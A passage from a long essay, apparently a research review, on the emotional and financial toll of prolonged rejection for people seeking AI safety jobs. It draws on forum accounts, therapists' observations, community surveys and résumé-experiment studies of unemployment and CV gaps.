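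Smaller losses are common. Both rmoehn and the Canadian developer had spent months or years learning skills that fade unless a job uses them. rmoehn expected to forget what he had learned about machine learning for the third time, and the developer's knowledge of AI policy was already going out of date.

Worry and exhaustion come up most often. The former aviation worker described loneliness, doubt and fear, and the Canadian developer described reaching a breaking point after putting life on hold for a year. Prometheus was anxious because a job still seemed possible, while the web developer had become too demotivated to try for one.

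The writers lost confidence that they had anything to offer, or that anyone would hire them, but hardly any stopped believing that AI safety mattered. rmoehn still wanted other people to stay in the field, and later coordinated applications for a round of AI Safety Camp. The Canadian developer ended by thanking everyone who was trying to help with AI. The generalists were more distrustful, but mostly of what the field said about its need for people like them.

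Some of these people could keep trying only until their money ran out, and whether they looked for another way to continue usually depended on their morale. rmoehn's full-time research ended when his funding did, but he gave up altogether because he didn't want to go back to combining study with part-time work. The web developer and the Canadian developer both stopped because they were exhausted. Alston's mentor is the clearest example of someone leaving for financial reasons, though that account is second-hand. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* recounts about seven months spent mainly on applications, ending in November 2025.

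Money and morale are hard to separate. A year without an offer is easier to bear with a salary coming in, and a discouraged person with ample savings can take a few months off and try again.

### People who got in, and people who had no regrets

A planning consultant in his late fifties received 50 rejections before MATS hired him as its operations director in June 2025. He had last applied for a job in 1994, and decided to change careers after talking to his son about the dangers of AI. He sent 24 applications in 2024 and 27 in the first four months of 2025.

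By the end of 2024 he had spent about 740 hours on the change. Only about 80 of those hours (11 percent) went on the 21 applications he had counted by then. That is about four hours per application, compared with around 15 in the 2019 log. Most of his other hours went on courses, podcasts, conferences, about 140 one-to-one conversations and some contract work.

He believed that MATS hired him for skills he had had all along. In the meantime, he had learned about the field and met people in it who could recommend him, including several known to the heads of MATS. Even so, in November 2024 he was very unsure that the change was possible, and a weekend retreat with other consultants helped restore his confidence. He called himself very privileged because he had financial flexibility, a supportive family and no strict deadline. His success is an argument for persistence, but it also fits Alston's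 suspicion that the people who get in are those who can afford to wait.

People who already have a good job in the field can also face years of rejection. When an undergraduate complained on the EA Forum of being rejected by every fellowship, one person replied that they had been rejected from every advertised AI safety fellowship and scholarship for at least five years. Yet this person was advising decision-makers at major technology organisations on AI safety, and politicians had cited their work in parliament twice in the previous year. The adviser explained that fellowship selectors look for people at a particular stage or in a particular place, and may reject someone who would suit another role perfectly. The adviser didn't say how they got started, so a beginner would find it hard to follow the same path.

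An applicant in South Africa took less of a risk than most by keeping their job and flat until a fellowship accepted them. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* is the applicant's account of applying to every open fellowship and getting several rejections before MATS accepted them in mid-November. They then resigned and gave up their flat, which they had six weeks to leave.

Giving up can also be temporary. One person who replied to rmoehn had decided in about 2004 or 2005 that they weren't cut out for alignment research. They left a doctorate and became a software engineer, which gave them confidence that they could do things well. In 2017 they noticed that they had some useful ideas about alignment, and they had worked on it since as an unpaid hobby.

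People also disagree about whether trying was worth it. The Canadian developer did not expect to regret the attempt, because studying policy had brought back the forgotten feeling of being good at something. The developer also thought that many people need to try and fail for some to succeed. rmoehn had made friends and learned things that he expected to use later. The web developer considered the year a failure, but took up dancing during it and found that this improved their health and happiness more than anything else they had ever done.

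The former aspirant with the relaxed machine learning job, by contrast, wished they had given up earlier, according to their comment on *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*. They thought it might have helped if guides to the field had plainly told weaker candidates not to try, though they weren't sure they would have believed such a warning. They also wanted careers advice written purely for the applicant's benefit, like the advice available for ordinary jobs and universities, because AI safety guides also serve the movement's interests.

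A blunt warning could have spared the first commenter some unhappiness, but one nearly drove another commenter in that discussion out of the field. At a workshop in 2015, a senior member of the community told this second commenter, who had been studying mathematics and computer science about two hours a day for almost seven months, that they were probably not smart enough to work on alignment. Other senior people encouraged the commenter to continue, and two years later the person who had given the warning admitted to having been wrong.

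### Who writes, and how they remember it

The thread with the web developer's story began because mariushobbhahn knew of many ambitious projects that were doing well and few that had failed, and wondered whether failures were rare or just hard to see. Justis, who replied after failing several times, suspected they were hard to see. Justis had been tempted not to post, in case admitting to failure made another one more likely. Denis made a related point in reply to Marais, saying that people who work at EA organisations mostly know people who got in, so they can sincerely believe that any committed applicant will get a job eventually.

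Some people stay quiet or leave out details because they fear how employers might react. One applicant used a pseudonym for *After one year of applying for EA jobs* so that future employers outside the movement wouldn't find the post, and removed their name from the linked CV after the post spread more widely than expected. Ávila wrote anonymously for a similar reason and later deleted a section on their background because it might have identified them. Without that section, readers can't judge how strong a candidate Ávila was.

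A collection of posts can show that something happens to applicants, but not how often, because nobody knows what share of people with mild or severe experiences write about them. Severe cases may be overrepresented because people with a grievance have more reason to write, or underrepresented because shame or exhaustion keeps them quiet. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1,000 people give up, of whom 900 settle into other work without much trouble and 100 are badly hurt. If 1 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second write about it, there will be 9 mild accounts and 10 severe ones, so severe cases will look about five times as common as they are. If 2 percent of the first group and only 1 percent of the second write, there will be 18 mild accounts and one severe one.

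Accounts also depend on when they were written. Ávila wrote while still waiting for answers, fearing that the motivation to write would fade after getting a job. If Ávila had waited for the acceptances that came later, the post might have been much more cheerful or never written. *Not knowing how this ends* similarly observes that people usually tell career-change stories after finding a job, when their earlier wandering can look like steps toward it.

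How people remember rejection also depends on what happened afterwards. On the EA Forum's *Rejection thread*, where people described old rejections, one contributor listed five between 2010 and 2019. The worst was for a research job whose work tests had taken up nearly a month of free time. All five had been painful, but the contributor realised while writing that they had since come up with stories in which the rejections were fine, or part of a good career. Someone still unemployed may instead remember every setback as a warning they should have heeded.

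rmoehn's post contains a rare record of an explanation changing, because he dated his additions. On 26 March 2020 he thought that his biggest mistake had been to chase results and jobs when he should have spent 2016 to 2018 learning the basics of machine learning. In December he thought that projects might have been all right after all, if he had stuck to one area, and that he should perhaps have chosen programming languages, which already interested him, over machine learning. By May 2021 he had added that staying in one area would also have helped him get to know its researchers. The facts had not changed, and each explanation is plausible. If he had published only the last one, it would have looked like a settled lesson.

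People can't know how their lives would have gone if they had chosen differently. Luisa, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, was devastated when the organisation rejected her in 2018. She took its advice to get research experience elsewhere and joined it in 2020. She thinks being open to rejection helped her, but says it is hard to know what would have happened otherwise. The Canadian developer was extremely burnt out before applying for any policy jobs. The search may have made this worse, but another three years of coding might have been just as bad.

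Prometheus felt sure that starting just one year earlier would have made everything radically easier. rmoehn and the web developer started earlier, in 2016 and 2017, when far fewer people were competing for the work, but neither got a job in the field.

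## What therapists, interviews and surveys report

Therapists and interviewers hear from people who would never write publicly about a failed job search, and they see enough cases to notice patterns. But none of the groups they describe is a random sample of applicants, and several are mostly people who already do the kind of work aspirants want.

### What therapists have noticed

*The Cost of Rejection* (2021) is a post by Daystar Eld, the pen name of a therapist who works with people in EA and the rationality community, an overlapping movement concerned with clear thinking. By then, Daystar Eld had been doing this work for more than two years, full time since early 2020. Clients often worried about how much good they were doing, whatever they came to discuss. Some who had struggled with rejection commented on drafts of the post.

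Daystar Eld thinks that rejection from a job people consider high-impact hurts more than most rejections, partly because it comes from people the applicant admires. Many newcomers already fear that they aren't good enough, and applying to work with these people takes courage. Grant rejections can hurt in a similar way, because applicants can often see what a funder has supported before and may feel inferior to everyone whose proposal succeeded.

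Each rejection is harder to take for someone who sees only a handful of worthwhile employers than for someone who would be happy at any of a hundred. This probably applies strongly to AI safety, where an applicant with a narrow speciality might exhaust every suitable employer in a single hiring season.

Daystar Eld also described very different reactions to rejection. Some people try harder, others take it as proof that they aren't good enough, and a number had burned out or felt unable to stay in EA. Daystar Eld had helped several clients take failure more lightly, but this could take a lot of time and energy. In exposure therapy, a therapist first makes the client feel safe, then teaches ways of coping, and only then introduces gradually harder situations. Job applications don't follow that order. An applicant's first serious attempt may end in an unexplained rejection after a long work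 test, so repeated rejection won't necessarily make anyone more resilient.

A psychotherapist who helps people working on AI safety published six disguised cases in 2023. One describes "Ezra", a recent graduate who had researched transformers, the type of model behind most modern language systems. The people already in the field seemed so talented that he could hardly bring himself to apply. When he did, every organisation rejected him. He lost motivation, and because he had bills to pay, he took a job outside AI safety, which made him sad.

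The other five cases have little to do with rejection:

- An engineer at an anti-ageing company quits because he thinks AI will make his work pointless, and wonders whether it is even worth flossing his teeth.
- An anxious woman feels worse because her therapist treats her fear of AI as irrational.
- A scientist who lives far from the main AI safety centres has nobody nearby to talk to about his work.
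- A student works on AI safety constantly until he burns out.
- An academic begins to doubt her own judgement because respected researchers dismiss the risks.

The psychotherapist chose these cases to illustrate different problems, so one in six doesn't estimate how often rejection is the cause. The cases do show that a person in Ezra's position can have many other troubles. A rejected applicant may also be frightened of AI and live far from anyone who shares the fear, and a job offer would not necessarily solve either problem.

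More recently, Rodriguez (2026), a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on threats to humanity's survival. Some clients were excited at first to find such important work, but could later slip into a constant, low-level state of emergency, checking the news compulsively and feeling unable to slow down.

Therapists see only people who look for help and can get it. Applicants whose savings are running out may stop paying for therapy just as things get worse, and those who took twenty rejections calmly have no reason to book a session. Therapists' reports are therefore much better evidence of the ways rejection can hurt applicants than of how common that harm is.

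### Interviews with people looking for EA jobs

*Thank You For Your Time* (Michaels, 2024) is the closest thing to a study of job seekers. Michaels had applied for 17 jobs at EA organisations, of which fifteen had rejected her and she had withdrawn from the other two. In August and September 2023 she ran a short online survey, advertised in two EA chat groups, an 80,000 Hours group on LinkedIn and the chat server of Successif, a careers service for mid-career professionals. She received 91 responses, nearly half from people with less than ten years' work experience and another 23 percent from students and recent graduates.

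Of the 84 people who described how they felt about their search, 75 (89 percent) mentioned something negative, such as stress, frustration or hopelessness. Ten gave neutral answers and five mentioned something positive, with a few people counted more than once. Michaels suspected that looking for a job is hard on people everywhere, but she had no comparison group of people applying for other kinds of work, so her results can't show whether EA job seekers feel worse than most.

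She then interviewed 19 of the 59 volunteers for about 15 minutes each. She took notes by hand, sorted their answers into 11 categories and grouped these into broader themes. She stopped when further interviews no longer seemed to add anything new. Some interviewees wanted to work in AI safety or AI governance, and others in animal welfare, climate change, global health or the protection of democracy.

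Applicants complained most about how employers treated them. Many called the hiring process a "black box" even when the employer had listed every stage on its website, because they didn't know how it would decide who passed. Some found "entry-level" jobs that required a doctorate or ten years' experience. Others saw an employer advertise the same job again after hundreds of people had applied, and began to wonder whether the job was real.

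For many of them, the worst part was not knowing why they had failed. After a long work test, they couldn't tell whether to write better cover letters, meet more people or learn more about the subject. Those who asked for feedback mostly received compliments, which didn't help them decide. They also couldn't tell whether every employer had rejected them for the same reason. In a later discussion of the study, Michaels added that people tended to feel slightly hostile toward employers who sent a form letter or didn't reply, but appreciated any personal comment, even one of little use.

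Money came up less often in the survey than in the interviews. Only four survey responses mentioned salary requirements, compared with 15 that mentioned low confidence, imposter syndrome (a persistent fear of not being good enough) or similar difficulties. But Michaels had asked what was stopping people from finding the right job, and a person can be short of money without that being why employers reject them. When she asked interviewees what would help most, several laughed and said "A job." Several were running out of savings. One had not worked full-time for years, and another had no reliable computer or internet connection at home and could apply for jobs only from work.

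Few of the interviewees can have faced prolonged rejection. They had been searching for between one month and three years, four months on average. If that average is a mean, the 19 searches total about 76 months. The longest accounts for 36 of those months and each of the others lasted at least one, so at most two others could have lasted a year or more. Michaels therefore mostly recorded how people feel in the first few months. People who had already given up were less likely to see her survey in a job seekers' chat group, and she did not interview employers or anyone they had hired.

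### Barriers in Australia and New Zealand

A fieldbuilder in Australia and New Zealand ran a study focused entirely on AI safety. It began with 35 interviews of about an hour each with people in technical and governance work, and many of the interviews had "a tinge of sadness". The fieldbuilder used the interviews to list 15 barriers and two common signs of poor mental health, then measured them in a survey. Of the 37 respondents, 20 were aspirants and 17 already worked in AI safety. Twenty-one were in or aiming for technical work, 13 governance and policy, and three fieldbuilding.

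Respondents rated each barrier from 0 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). The table gives the average ratings for six of the 15.

| Barrier | Everyone | Governance | Technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of local, well-paid safety jobs | 3.11 | 3.46 | 2.81 |
| Lack of mentorship | 3.03 | 2.62 | 3.30 |
| Not knowing how much more to learn | 2.72 | 3.08 | 2.55 |
| Difficulty finding a way through the funding system | 2.47 | 2.69 | 2.30 |
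| Lack of money, for instance to take unpaid time off to study | 2.24 | 2.92 | 1.90 |
| Lack of good feedback on their safety work | 2.08 | 1.23 | 2.50 |

The lack of local jobs had the highest average, which is unsurprising in two countries so far from San Francisco and London. Lack of money ranked ninth of the 15 barriers overall, but third among governance people and twelfth among technical people. Technical people may have better-paid jobs to fall back on, as several of the programmers who wrote about giving up did, while people trained in policy may find it harder to save for a few months of study. The survey didn't ask about income, so this is only a guess.

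The two groups' average ratings on money differ by about one point, but the groups are small. If individual ratings typically varied by 1.5 points around the average, which is plausible on a scale of this length, chance alone could produce a gap of about that size in either direction. The result is weak evidence on its own, but it is worth checking in a larger survey.

Of the 36 people who answered the question about loneliness, 14 (39 percent) often or always felt lonely or disconnected while pursuing a safety career, and another 12 sometimes did. About 83 percent at least sometimes experienced low confidence, self-doubt or fear of failure. Loneliness differed little between governance and technical people. Comparing the 20 aspirants with the 17 people who had jobs would be more useful for understanding rejection, but with groups that small, only a very large difference would be convincing.

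The fieldbuilder said they were neither a social scientist nor a statistician and warned that there would be errors. They asked about barriers to doing useful work because they wanted to know which problems their own organisation should work on. Someone who had spent their savings without success and someone who had never been able to afford to try might both give "lack of money" a 5.

### Surveys of the EA movement

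Larger surveys cover EA as a whole and include only a few relevant questions. In the 2019 EA Survey, Rethink Charity asked people what was keeping them from getting more involved. Of the 1,756 who answered, 29 percent said there weren't enough jobs that seemed a good fit, and 23 percent said it was too hard to get an EA job. These were two of the four most common barriers. Among people who planned to work at an EA non-profit, 36 percent said it was too hard to get an EA job.

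The survey also included 607 people who had applied or planned to apply to an EA organisation but had never worked at one, and 296 people who had worked at one. These figures can't be used to estimate the chances of getting a job, because many of the 607 had not applied yet and the 296 included people who had since left. Half of those who described their career plans named only one broad path. Rethink Charity suggested that this might help explain the disillusionment around EA jobs, since people with a single plan have no alternative if it fails.

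The survey was not specifically about AI safety, although reducing AI risk was among the causes respondents most often wanted to work on. It is also seven years old, and readers could have taken "EA job" to mean either a job at an EA organisation or any job that does a lot of good.

Results on mental health are more encouraging. In the 2022 EA Survey, 37 percent of respondents thought their experience of EA had improved their mental health, 36 percent thought it had made no difference, and 16 percent thought it had made things worse. Most of this last group reported a modest decline, and fewer than 3 percent of all respondents reported a large one. In *Positive effects of EA on mental health*, the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism cites this survey as the most representative evidence available and concludes that EA is probably neutral or good for most people who engage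 with it. The team points to a sense of purpose and friends with similar values as likely reasons.

Very involved people were more likely than others to report a change in either direction, so an average could hide harm to some of them. The question also covered EA as a whole, so an applicant who had made close friends through a local group and then spent a miserable year looking for work could truthfully have answered that EA had done them good overall.

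In the same survey, about 84 percent of respondents thought they would probably still be involved three years later, and 5 percent thought they probably wouldn't. People who prioritized long-term causes, which include AI risk, were somewhat more likely to expect to stay. The community health team acknowledges that people who have already left the movement are unlikely to answer its annual survey. If prolonged rejection drives people out, the survey misses the people most affected by it.

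Earlier surveys devoted to mental health add little about job searches. *EA Mental Health Survey Results and Analysis*, based on 303 people, found a slight link between more involvement and better mental health, but it could easily be chance. The next survey, *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results*, collected the experiences of people who were already struggling and did not try to measure how common their problems were.

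Rethink Wellbeing, a non-profit that runs mental health programmes for people in EA, closed a survey on mental health and productivity on 15 March 2026. It promised results for the whole community in April or May, but none seem to have appeared yet.

### A 2026 survey of people in high-impact work

In 2026 the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking surveyed people about the psychological difficulties of working on problems such as AI safety, climate change, animal welfare and global health. It posted an invitation on the EA Forum to anyone who did such work or had done it before. The invitation didn't mention people still trying to find such work.

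Spencer Greenberg, who founded the website, discussed the results on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, and Rodriguez puts the total at about 80. Most were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. The median respondent picked six difficulties from a list. Fifty-nine percent reported some experience of burnout, 56 percent guilt, and 54 percent anxiety or worry about their work. Fifty-two percent felt that their difficulties reduced their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45 percent had considered cutting back or leaving.

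Very few had symptoms severe enough to suggest generalised anxiety disorder or major depression. Asked how this could be true of people who were thinking of leaving, Greenberg replied that people can suffer in ways these two disorders don't cover. "Burnout", for instance, could mean anything from a loss of motivation to being too stressed to function. The results describe people who are mostly able to work but find it a strain.

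The percentages are rough. A figure of 45 percent from 80 randomly chosen people would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. But people chose whether to take part, and people with psychological difficulties are more interested in a survey on the subject. If people with experience of burnout were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, a true rate of 42 percent would produce the reported 59 percent. The worst affected may also have lacked the energy to answer, which would lower the reported figure.

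People who have the jobs that aspirants want are often unhappy too. Sixty percent of these respondents reported imposter syndrome, though most respondents presumably had such jobs. Someone who feels anxious, guilty and inadequate after a year of applying might therefore still feel that way after being hired, so blaming rejection for all of an aspirant's distress would overstate its effects. However, according to Rodriguez, some respondents said that starting concrete work had made them less anxious. Applicants worry about the same dangers without that relief, unless they find something useful to do in the meantime.

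### Two explanations for the distress

The survey started an argument on the EA Forum about what causes the distress. One view is that people suffer because they think about catastrophe all day and feel responsible for preventing it. A commenter named Bene, who doesn't work in the field, argued that much of the distress could instead come from ordinary working conditions: long hours, competition for status, uncertain careers and a willingness to sacrifice everything else to succeed. Bene also pointed out that the first explanation is flattering, since it implies that people in AI safety suffer because their work is so important, so a group might accept it too readily.

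To support this, Bene used a chatbot to find comparable figures for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, who also compete for scarce permanent jobs.

| Difficulty | 2026 survey | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% | 78% of doctoral students in a worldwide survey had work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% of Australian doctoral students often had such thoughts |
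| Anxiety | 54% said they felt anxious or worried | 17% of doctoral students had clinically significant symptoms |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% of doctoral students had clinically significant symptoms of depression |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% of doctoral researchers around Berlin were severely lonely during the pandemic |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered leaving or cutting back | 51% of postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns |

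Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures, arguing that academia is notorious for low pay, a surplus of people with doctorates and a lack of secure jobs, whereas AI safety has plenty of money. If people in AI safety are just as anxious without those problems, the commenter reasoned, something else must be harming them. The commenter suggested the cumulative effect of thinking about disaster, which could resemble the trauma that some people develop from working with victims.

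Bene replied that AI safety does have those problems, at least for anyone without a permanent job. In a dataset of 647 people who had completed one of nine advanced fellowships, 21.5 percent had also done another of the nine. Among former MATS fellows, 63 percent had applied for independent research funding as soon as the programme ended. Some fellowships pay better than academia, but a postdoctoral contract usually lasts for years, so a career in AI safety may be even less secure than an academic one. Bene did not deny that fear of catastrophe also plays a part.

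These numbers give little support to either argument, because the two columns of the table measure different things. The 2026 figures count people who picked a difficulty from a list, while the academic figures for anxiety and depression count people whose symptoms passed a clinical threshold. Many more people feel worried about their work than have symptoms that severe. In the closest comparison available, academics seem to be worse off. 17 percent of doctoral students had clinically significant anxiety, while "very few" people in the 2026 survey appeared to have an anxiety disorder. But Greenberg gave no exact figure, and the questionnaires may have differed.

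The kinds of difficulty people reported support the ordinary explanation slightly more. Trouble switching off and imposter syndrome, the two most common, occur in many demanding jobs. Fear of death, which is much more obviously connected with catastrophe, affected only 22 percent. But guilt fits either explanation. A researcher might feel guilty about taking a weekend off because humanity is in danger, or because everyone else in the office is working.

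Comparing respondents who work on AI with those who work on global health could test the first explanation, since both groups deal with enormous suffering but only those working on AI expect that everyone might die. Comparing people on three-month contracts with people in permanent jobs could test the second. Neither comparison seems to be available. Bene also found no published count of how many people in AI safety have stable jobs, although 80,000 Hours has been collecting something like a census since 2024.

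A third commenter thought that both the distress and the willingness to take risks come from a belief that the work is extraordinarily important, which leads people to make drastic career changes, work very hard and worry more. This fits Daystar Eld's view that a rejection hurts more when the job seems so important. If so, the two explanations are especially hard to separate for aspirants. They face many rejections because of short contracts and repeated selection, and their fear for the future makes each one feel more serious.

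If insecure work causes most of the harm, longer contracts and more predictable hiring should help more than therapy aimed at fear of AI. Bene hoped that AI safety could learn from what universities have already tried, but the commenter who disagreed noted that universities have known about their problem for decades without solving it.

### The missing comparison with accepted applicants

None of these studies compares people rejected by AI safety organisations with similar people who were accepted, so it is unclear how much of an aspirant's distress comes from rejection. Fear of AI, an existing tendency to worry or having few friends nearby could cause distress in both groups. Distress may also contribute to rejection, since an exhausted applicant may do worse in interviews.

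It would be more informative to follow people who only just got into a programme and people who only just missed out than to simply compare employed people with aspirants, because employed people and aspirants differ in experience, savings and probably confidence. Selectors are unreliable near the cut-off, so people just above and just below it should be fairly similar in ability. MATS, for instance, could ask everyone due to receive an offer or a waiting-list place about their mood, savings and plans before announcing its decisions, then ask again six and twelve months later.

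Even this would leave much uncertainty. In summer 2026 the two groups totalled 189 people. If all of them had answered and about half had reported burnout, a difference of less than 15 percentage points could easily have been due to chance. Some people on the waiting list would later get a place or join a different fellowship, which would shrink the comparison further. Several programmes would probably need to pool their results. They would also have to keep in touch with people who had stopped applying, who have the least reason to reply to an organisation that turned them down.

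## Studies of long job searches and rejection in other occupations

Nobody seems to have followed accepted and rejected AI safety applicants over time, but there are similar studies of other occupations. Psychologists have measured people's mental health before and after they lost a job, and economists have sent out thousands of invented applications to see how employers react to a gap in a CV. Other researchers have tracked scientists who narrowly missed a grant, and young musicians who felt drawn to a career that is hard to enter. These studies can show the effects of a setback much better than a survey of volunteers can, but few of the people studied were in the same position as someone applying for AI safety fellowships.

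### Unemployment and mental health

*Unemployment impairs mental health* (Paul and Moser, 2009) combined 237 studies that measured people once and 87 that measured the same people more than once. On average, unemployed people were about half a standard deviation more distressed than employed people. If distress follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen unemployed person would be more distressed than a randomly chosen employed person about 64 percent of the time. About 34 percent of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16 percent of employed people.

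Distressed people may be more likely to lose their jobs and slower to find new ones, so a comparison at a single moment can't show whether unemployment or distress came first. Studies that follow the same people can check whether distress rises after someone loses a job and falls after they find another. Natural experiments such as factory closures also help, because nearly everyone at the factory loses their job, whatever their state of mind. Paul and Moser found that both kinds of evidence supported the view that unemployment causes distress. They also found that distressed people fared worse in keeping and finding jobs, but this effect was weak.

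Older reviews of the same kind of evidence had seemed inconsistent. Paul and Moser traced this to an effect of repeated testing. People tend to report fewer symptoms the second time they fill in a questionnaire, which can hide some of the harm of losing a job in between.

Picchio (2023), in *Unemployment and health*, a review of research by economists, cites two studies from 2009 that found unemployment did no damage to mental or physical health. The Institute for Work & Health's *Unemployment and mental health* (2009), a briefing from a Canadian research organisation, reports strong evidence that the effect also runs the other way, with poor mental health raising a person's risk of unemployment. Picchio also cites a study in which the partners of laid-off workers suffered almost as much as the workers, a cost that surveys of applicants would miss.

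Unemployment distressed blue-collar workers more than white-collar workers in Paul and Moser's data, so the average probably overstates the effect on a programmer or policy graduate. But *Psychological and Physical Well-Being During Unemployment* (2005), an earlier meta-analysis of 104 studies by McKee-Ryan and colleagues, found that education and demographic characteristics mattered less to unemployed people's well-being than factors such as how central work was to their lives, how they interpreted their situation, and whether they had money, friends and a structure to their days. A degree may therefore do little to protect an aspirant who thinks AI safety is the only work worth doing.

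The psychologist Marie Jahoda argued in 1982 that unemployment harms people by taking away not only their income but also regular activity, a timetable, contact with other people and part of their identity. Many aspirants have jobs, and one who stays in a software job keeps all of these things even if every safety organisation rejects them. An aspirant who quits to study machine learning alone loses most of them immediately, before any rejection, though a fellowship restores them for a few months.

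The total effect of unemployment on a group of aspirants therefore depends heavily on how many of them are out of work. Among the MATS fellows who answered its follow-up, 17 percent were. If unemployment caused the whole 18-point difference between Paul and Moser's two groups, a similar group of 100 aspirants would contain about three extra people with psychological problems. This is only a rough guide. Both meta-analyses found that the effect varied with the length of unemployment, so an overall average doesn't give a figure for people out of work for a year or more.

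Insecure work may be a more common problem for aspirants than unemployment. A meta-analysis found that people who feared losing their jobs were about as likely as unemployed people to have depressive symptoms later, or perhaps slightly more likely. This fits the suggestion, made in the argument over the 2026 survey, that short contracts cause much of the distress in AI safety. Fellows differ a little from people who fear redundancy, though, because they know exactly when their job will end and worry instead about what comes next.

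### Gaps in a CV

The longer people have been unemployed, the less likely they are to find work in any given month. *Factors Determining Callbacks to Job Applications by the Unemployed* (Farber, Silverman and von Wachter, 2015) reports that in American data for 2008 to 2014, the monthly chance fell from about 25 percent early in a spell of unemployment to about 10 percent after a year. The most employable people tend to get hired first, so those still looking after a year would have had poorer chances from the start. The decline therefore doesn't prove that employers penalize applicants for long gaps in employment.

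A résumé experiment avoids this problem by using invented applicants. Researchers write realistic CVs, give each one a gap of random length, send them to real vacancies and count the replies. Because the gaps are random, a consistent difference in replies must come from how employers react to them.

For *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions*, Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo (2013) sent about 12,000 CVs to 3,000 vacancies in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas. The jobs were in sales, customer service and office administration, and the CVs of unemployed applicants showed gaps of one to 36 months. Employers invited about 7 percent of applicants with a one-month gap to an interview, but only about 4 percent of those with an eight-month gap. After eight months, a longer gap made almost no further difference.

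For someone who sends 20 applications, a fall from 7 to 4 percent would lower the chance of getting at least one interview from about 77 to 56 percent, assuming that employers decide independently. This relative fall of around 45 percent is larger than the effect in a well-known American experiment on racial discrimination, in which CVs with black-sounding names drew about 33 percent fewer callbacks than those with white-sounding names.

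The fall was steeper in cities where jobs were easy to find. Kroft and colleagues think this is because employers treat a long gap as a sign that other employers have already found a problem with the person. A gap is weaker evidence in a city with few jobs, since many good workers have one. Loss of skills alone would not readily explain the difference, because people's skills fade wherever they live.

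*Factors Determining Callbacks to Job Applications* (Farber, Silverman and von Wachter, 2016) found no clear link between how long applicants had been unemployed and how often employers called them back. The researchers sent 12,224 CVs from invented applicants to 4,594 vacancies for administrative jobs in eight American cities between 2012 and 2014. All the applicants were women aged 35 to 58 with a bachelor's degree and plenty of office experience. Each had just become unemployed or had been out of work for 4, 12, 24 or 52 weeks. About 10 percent of the applications got a callback.

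Other experiments are similarly divided. Farber and colleagues compared their results with those of Kroft and colleagues, Oberholzer-Gee (2008) in Switzerland, Eriksson and Rooth (2014) in Sweden, and Ghayad (2013) and Nunley and colleagues (2014) in the United States.

| Experiment | Invented applicants | Jobs | Months out of work | Effect of a longer gap on callbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oberholzer-Gee | Women aged 25–29 | Administrative | 6–30 | Positive below 12 months, negative above 18 |
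| Kroft and colleagues | Men and women aged 19–40, with and without degrees | Sales, customer service, administrative | 1–36 | Negative, mostly in the first eight months |
| Ghayad | Male graduates aged 25–30 | Professional, sales, administrative | 1–12 | Negative |
| Eriksson and Rooth | Men and women aged 20–30 | 13 occupations | 0–9 | Negative at nine months for less skilled jobs, otherwise none |
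| Nunley and colleagues | Graduates aged 25–26 | Marketing, sales, junior management | 3–12 | None |
| Farber and colleagues | Female graduates aged 35–58 | Administrative | 0–12 | None |

Employment gaps seem to hurt highly educated applicants less. Neither Farber nor Nunley found any effect on graduates, and Eriksson and Rooth found none for jobs that require a degree, but Ghayad did find an effect on graduates.

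Farber and colleagues obtained Kroft's data and tested several explanations for why their results differed. Kroft had counted only invitations to interview, while Farber counted any callback, but in Kroft's data callbacks of any kind also fell with time out of work. They still fell when the analysis was limited to administrative jobs, and the choice of cities didn't seem to explain the difference either.

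Kroft found the strongest effect in the cities with the most jobs. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that Kroft's applications went out earlier in the recovery from the 2008 recession, when employers could be choosier. That explanation predicts the strongest effect in the cities with the fewest jobs.

Age looked like a more promising explanation for the studies' different results. Almost all of Kroft's applicants were 33 or younger, and a gap may stand out more in a short work history than in one with 20 years of steady jobs. The drop in callbacks was steepest for applicants aged 19 to 22, at about half a percentage point for each month out of work. But it was also steeper for people in their thirties (about 0.27 points a month) than for those aged 23 to 26 (0.08 points), so the effect did not steadily weaken with age. Farber and colleagues admitted that their attempts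 to reconcile the studies were ad hoc, and warned against applying the results of any one experiment to other settings.

Chance may explain part of the disagreement. In Kroft's data, callbacks for administrative jobs fell by 0.08 percentage points a month. Farber's estimate was close to zero, but its margin of error was about 0.12 points, so it doesn't rule out a fall of that size. However, callbacks were nearly three times as common in Farber's experiment, so the same proportional fall would have been about 0.23 points a month, which Farber's data do rule out.

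A later experiment partly reconciled the earlier findings. Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2019), in *Whom Do Employers Want?*, again found that gaps of up to 24 weeks made no difference, but applicants who had been out of work for 52 weeks got fewer callbacks than the rest. Rejection also counts as prolonged from one year, so an aspiring researcher who spends that year without a job may have reason to worry about how ordinary employers will react.

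None of these experiments covered software engineers, machine learning researchers or policy analysts. The invented applicants also had empty gaps, whereas an aspiring safety researcher can usually list a fellowship, a research project or some published code. A safety organisation may count that work as experience, but an ordinary technology company might value only the code, or wonder whether the applicant will leave as soon as a safety job comes up. Researchers could test this by sending employers CVs that differ only in how the applicant spent one year, with the year left blank, spent on independent safety research or spent in an ordinary software job.

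Résumé experiments also measure only employers' first response to a stranger's application. They can't show who gets hired or how a former mentor's recommendation affects the outcome. The safety employers MATS interviewed gave such recommendations a lot of weight, so an employment gap probably does less harm to an applicant who made good contacts during it.

Taking any available job to pay the rent may not help someone's search for a better one. In two of their four rounds of applications, Farber and colleagues gave some applicants an "interim" job as a cashier, shop assistant or restaurant server. These applicants had about 27 percent lower odds of a callback than similar applicants without one. Nunley and colleagues also found that graduates working in jobs that didn't need a degree got fewer callbacks. Farber and colleagues concluded that people might do better to stay unemployed, or at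 least to leave the interim job off their CV.

An aspiring researcher who is running out of money can't easily follow the first half of that advice. But a programmer who does ordinary software work between applications has no similar mismatch to explain to a software company. Generalists who take unrelated work are probably at greater risk, though no experiment has tested this in AI safety.

### Scientists who narrowly missed a grant

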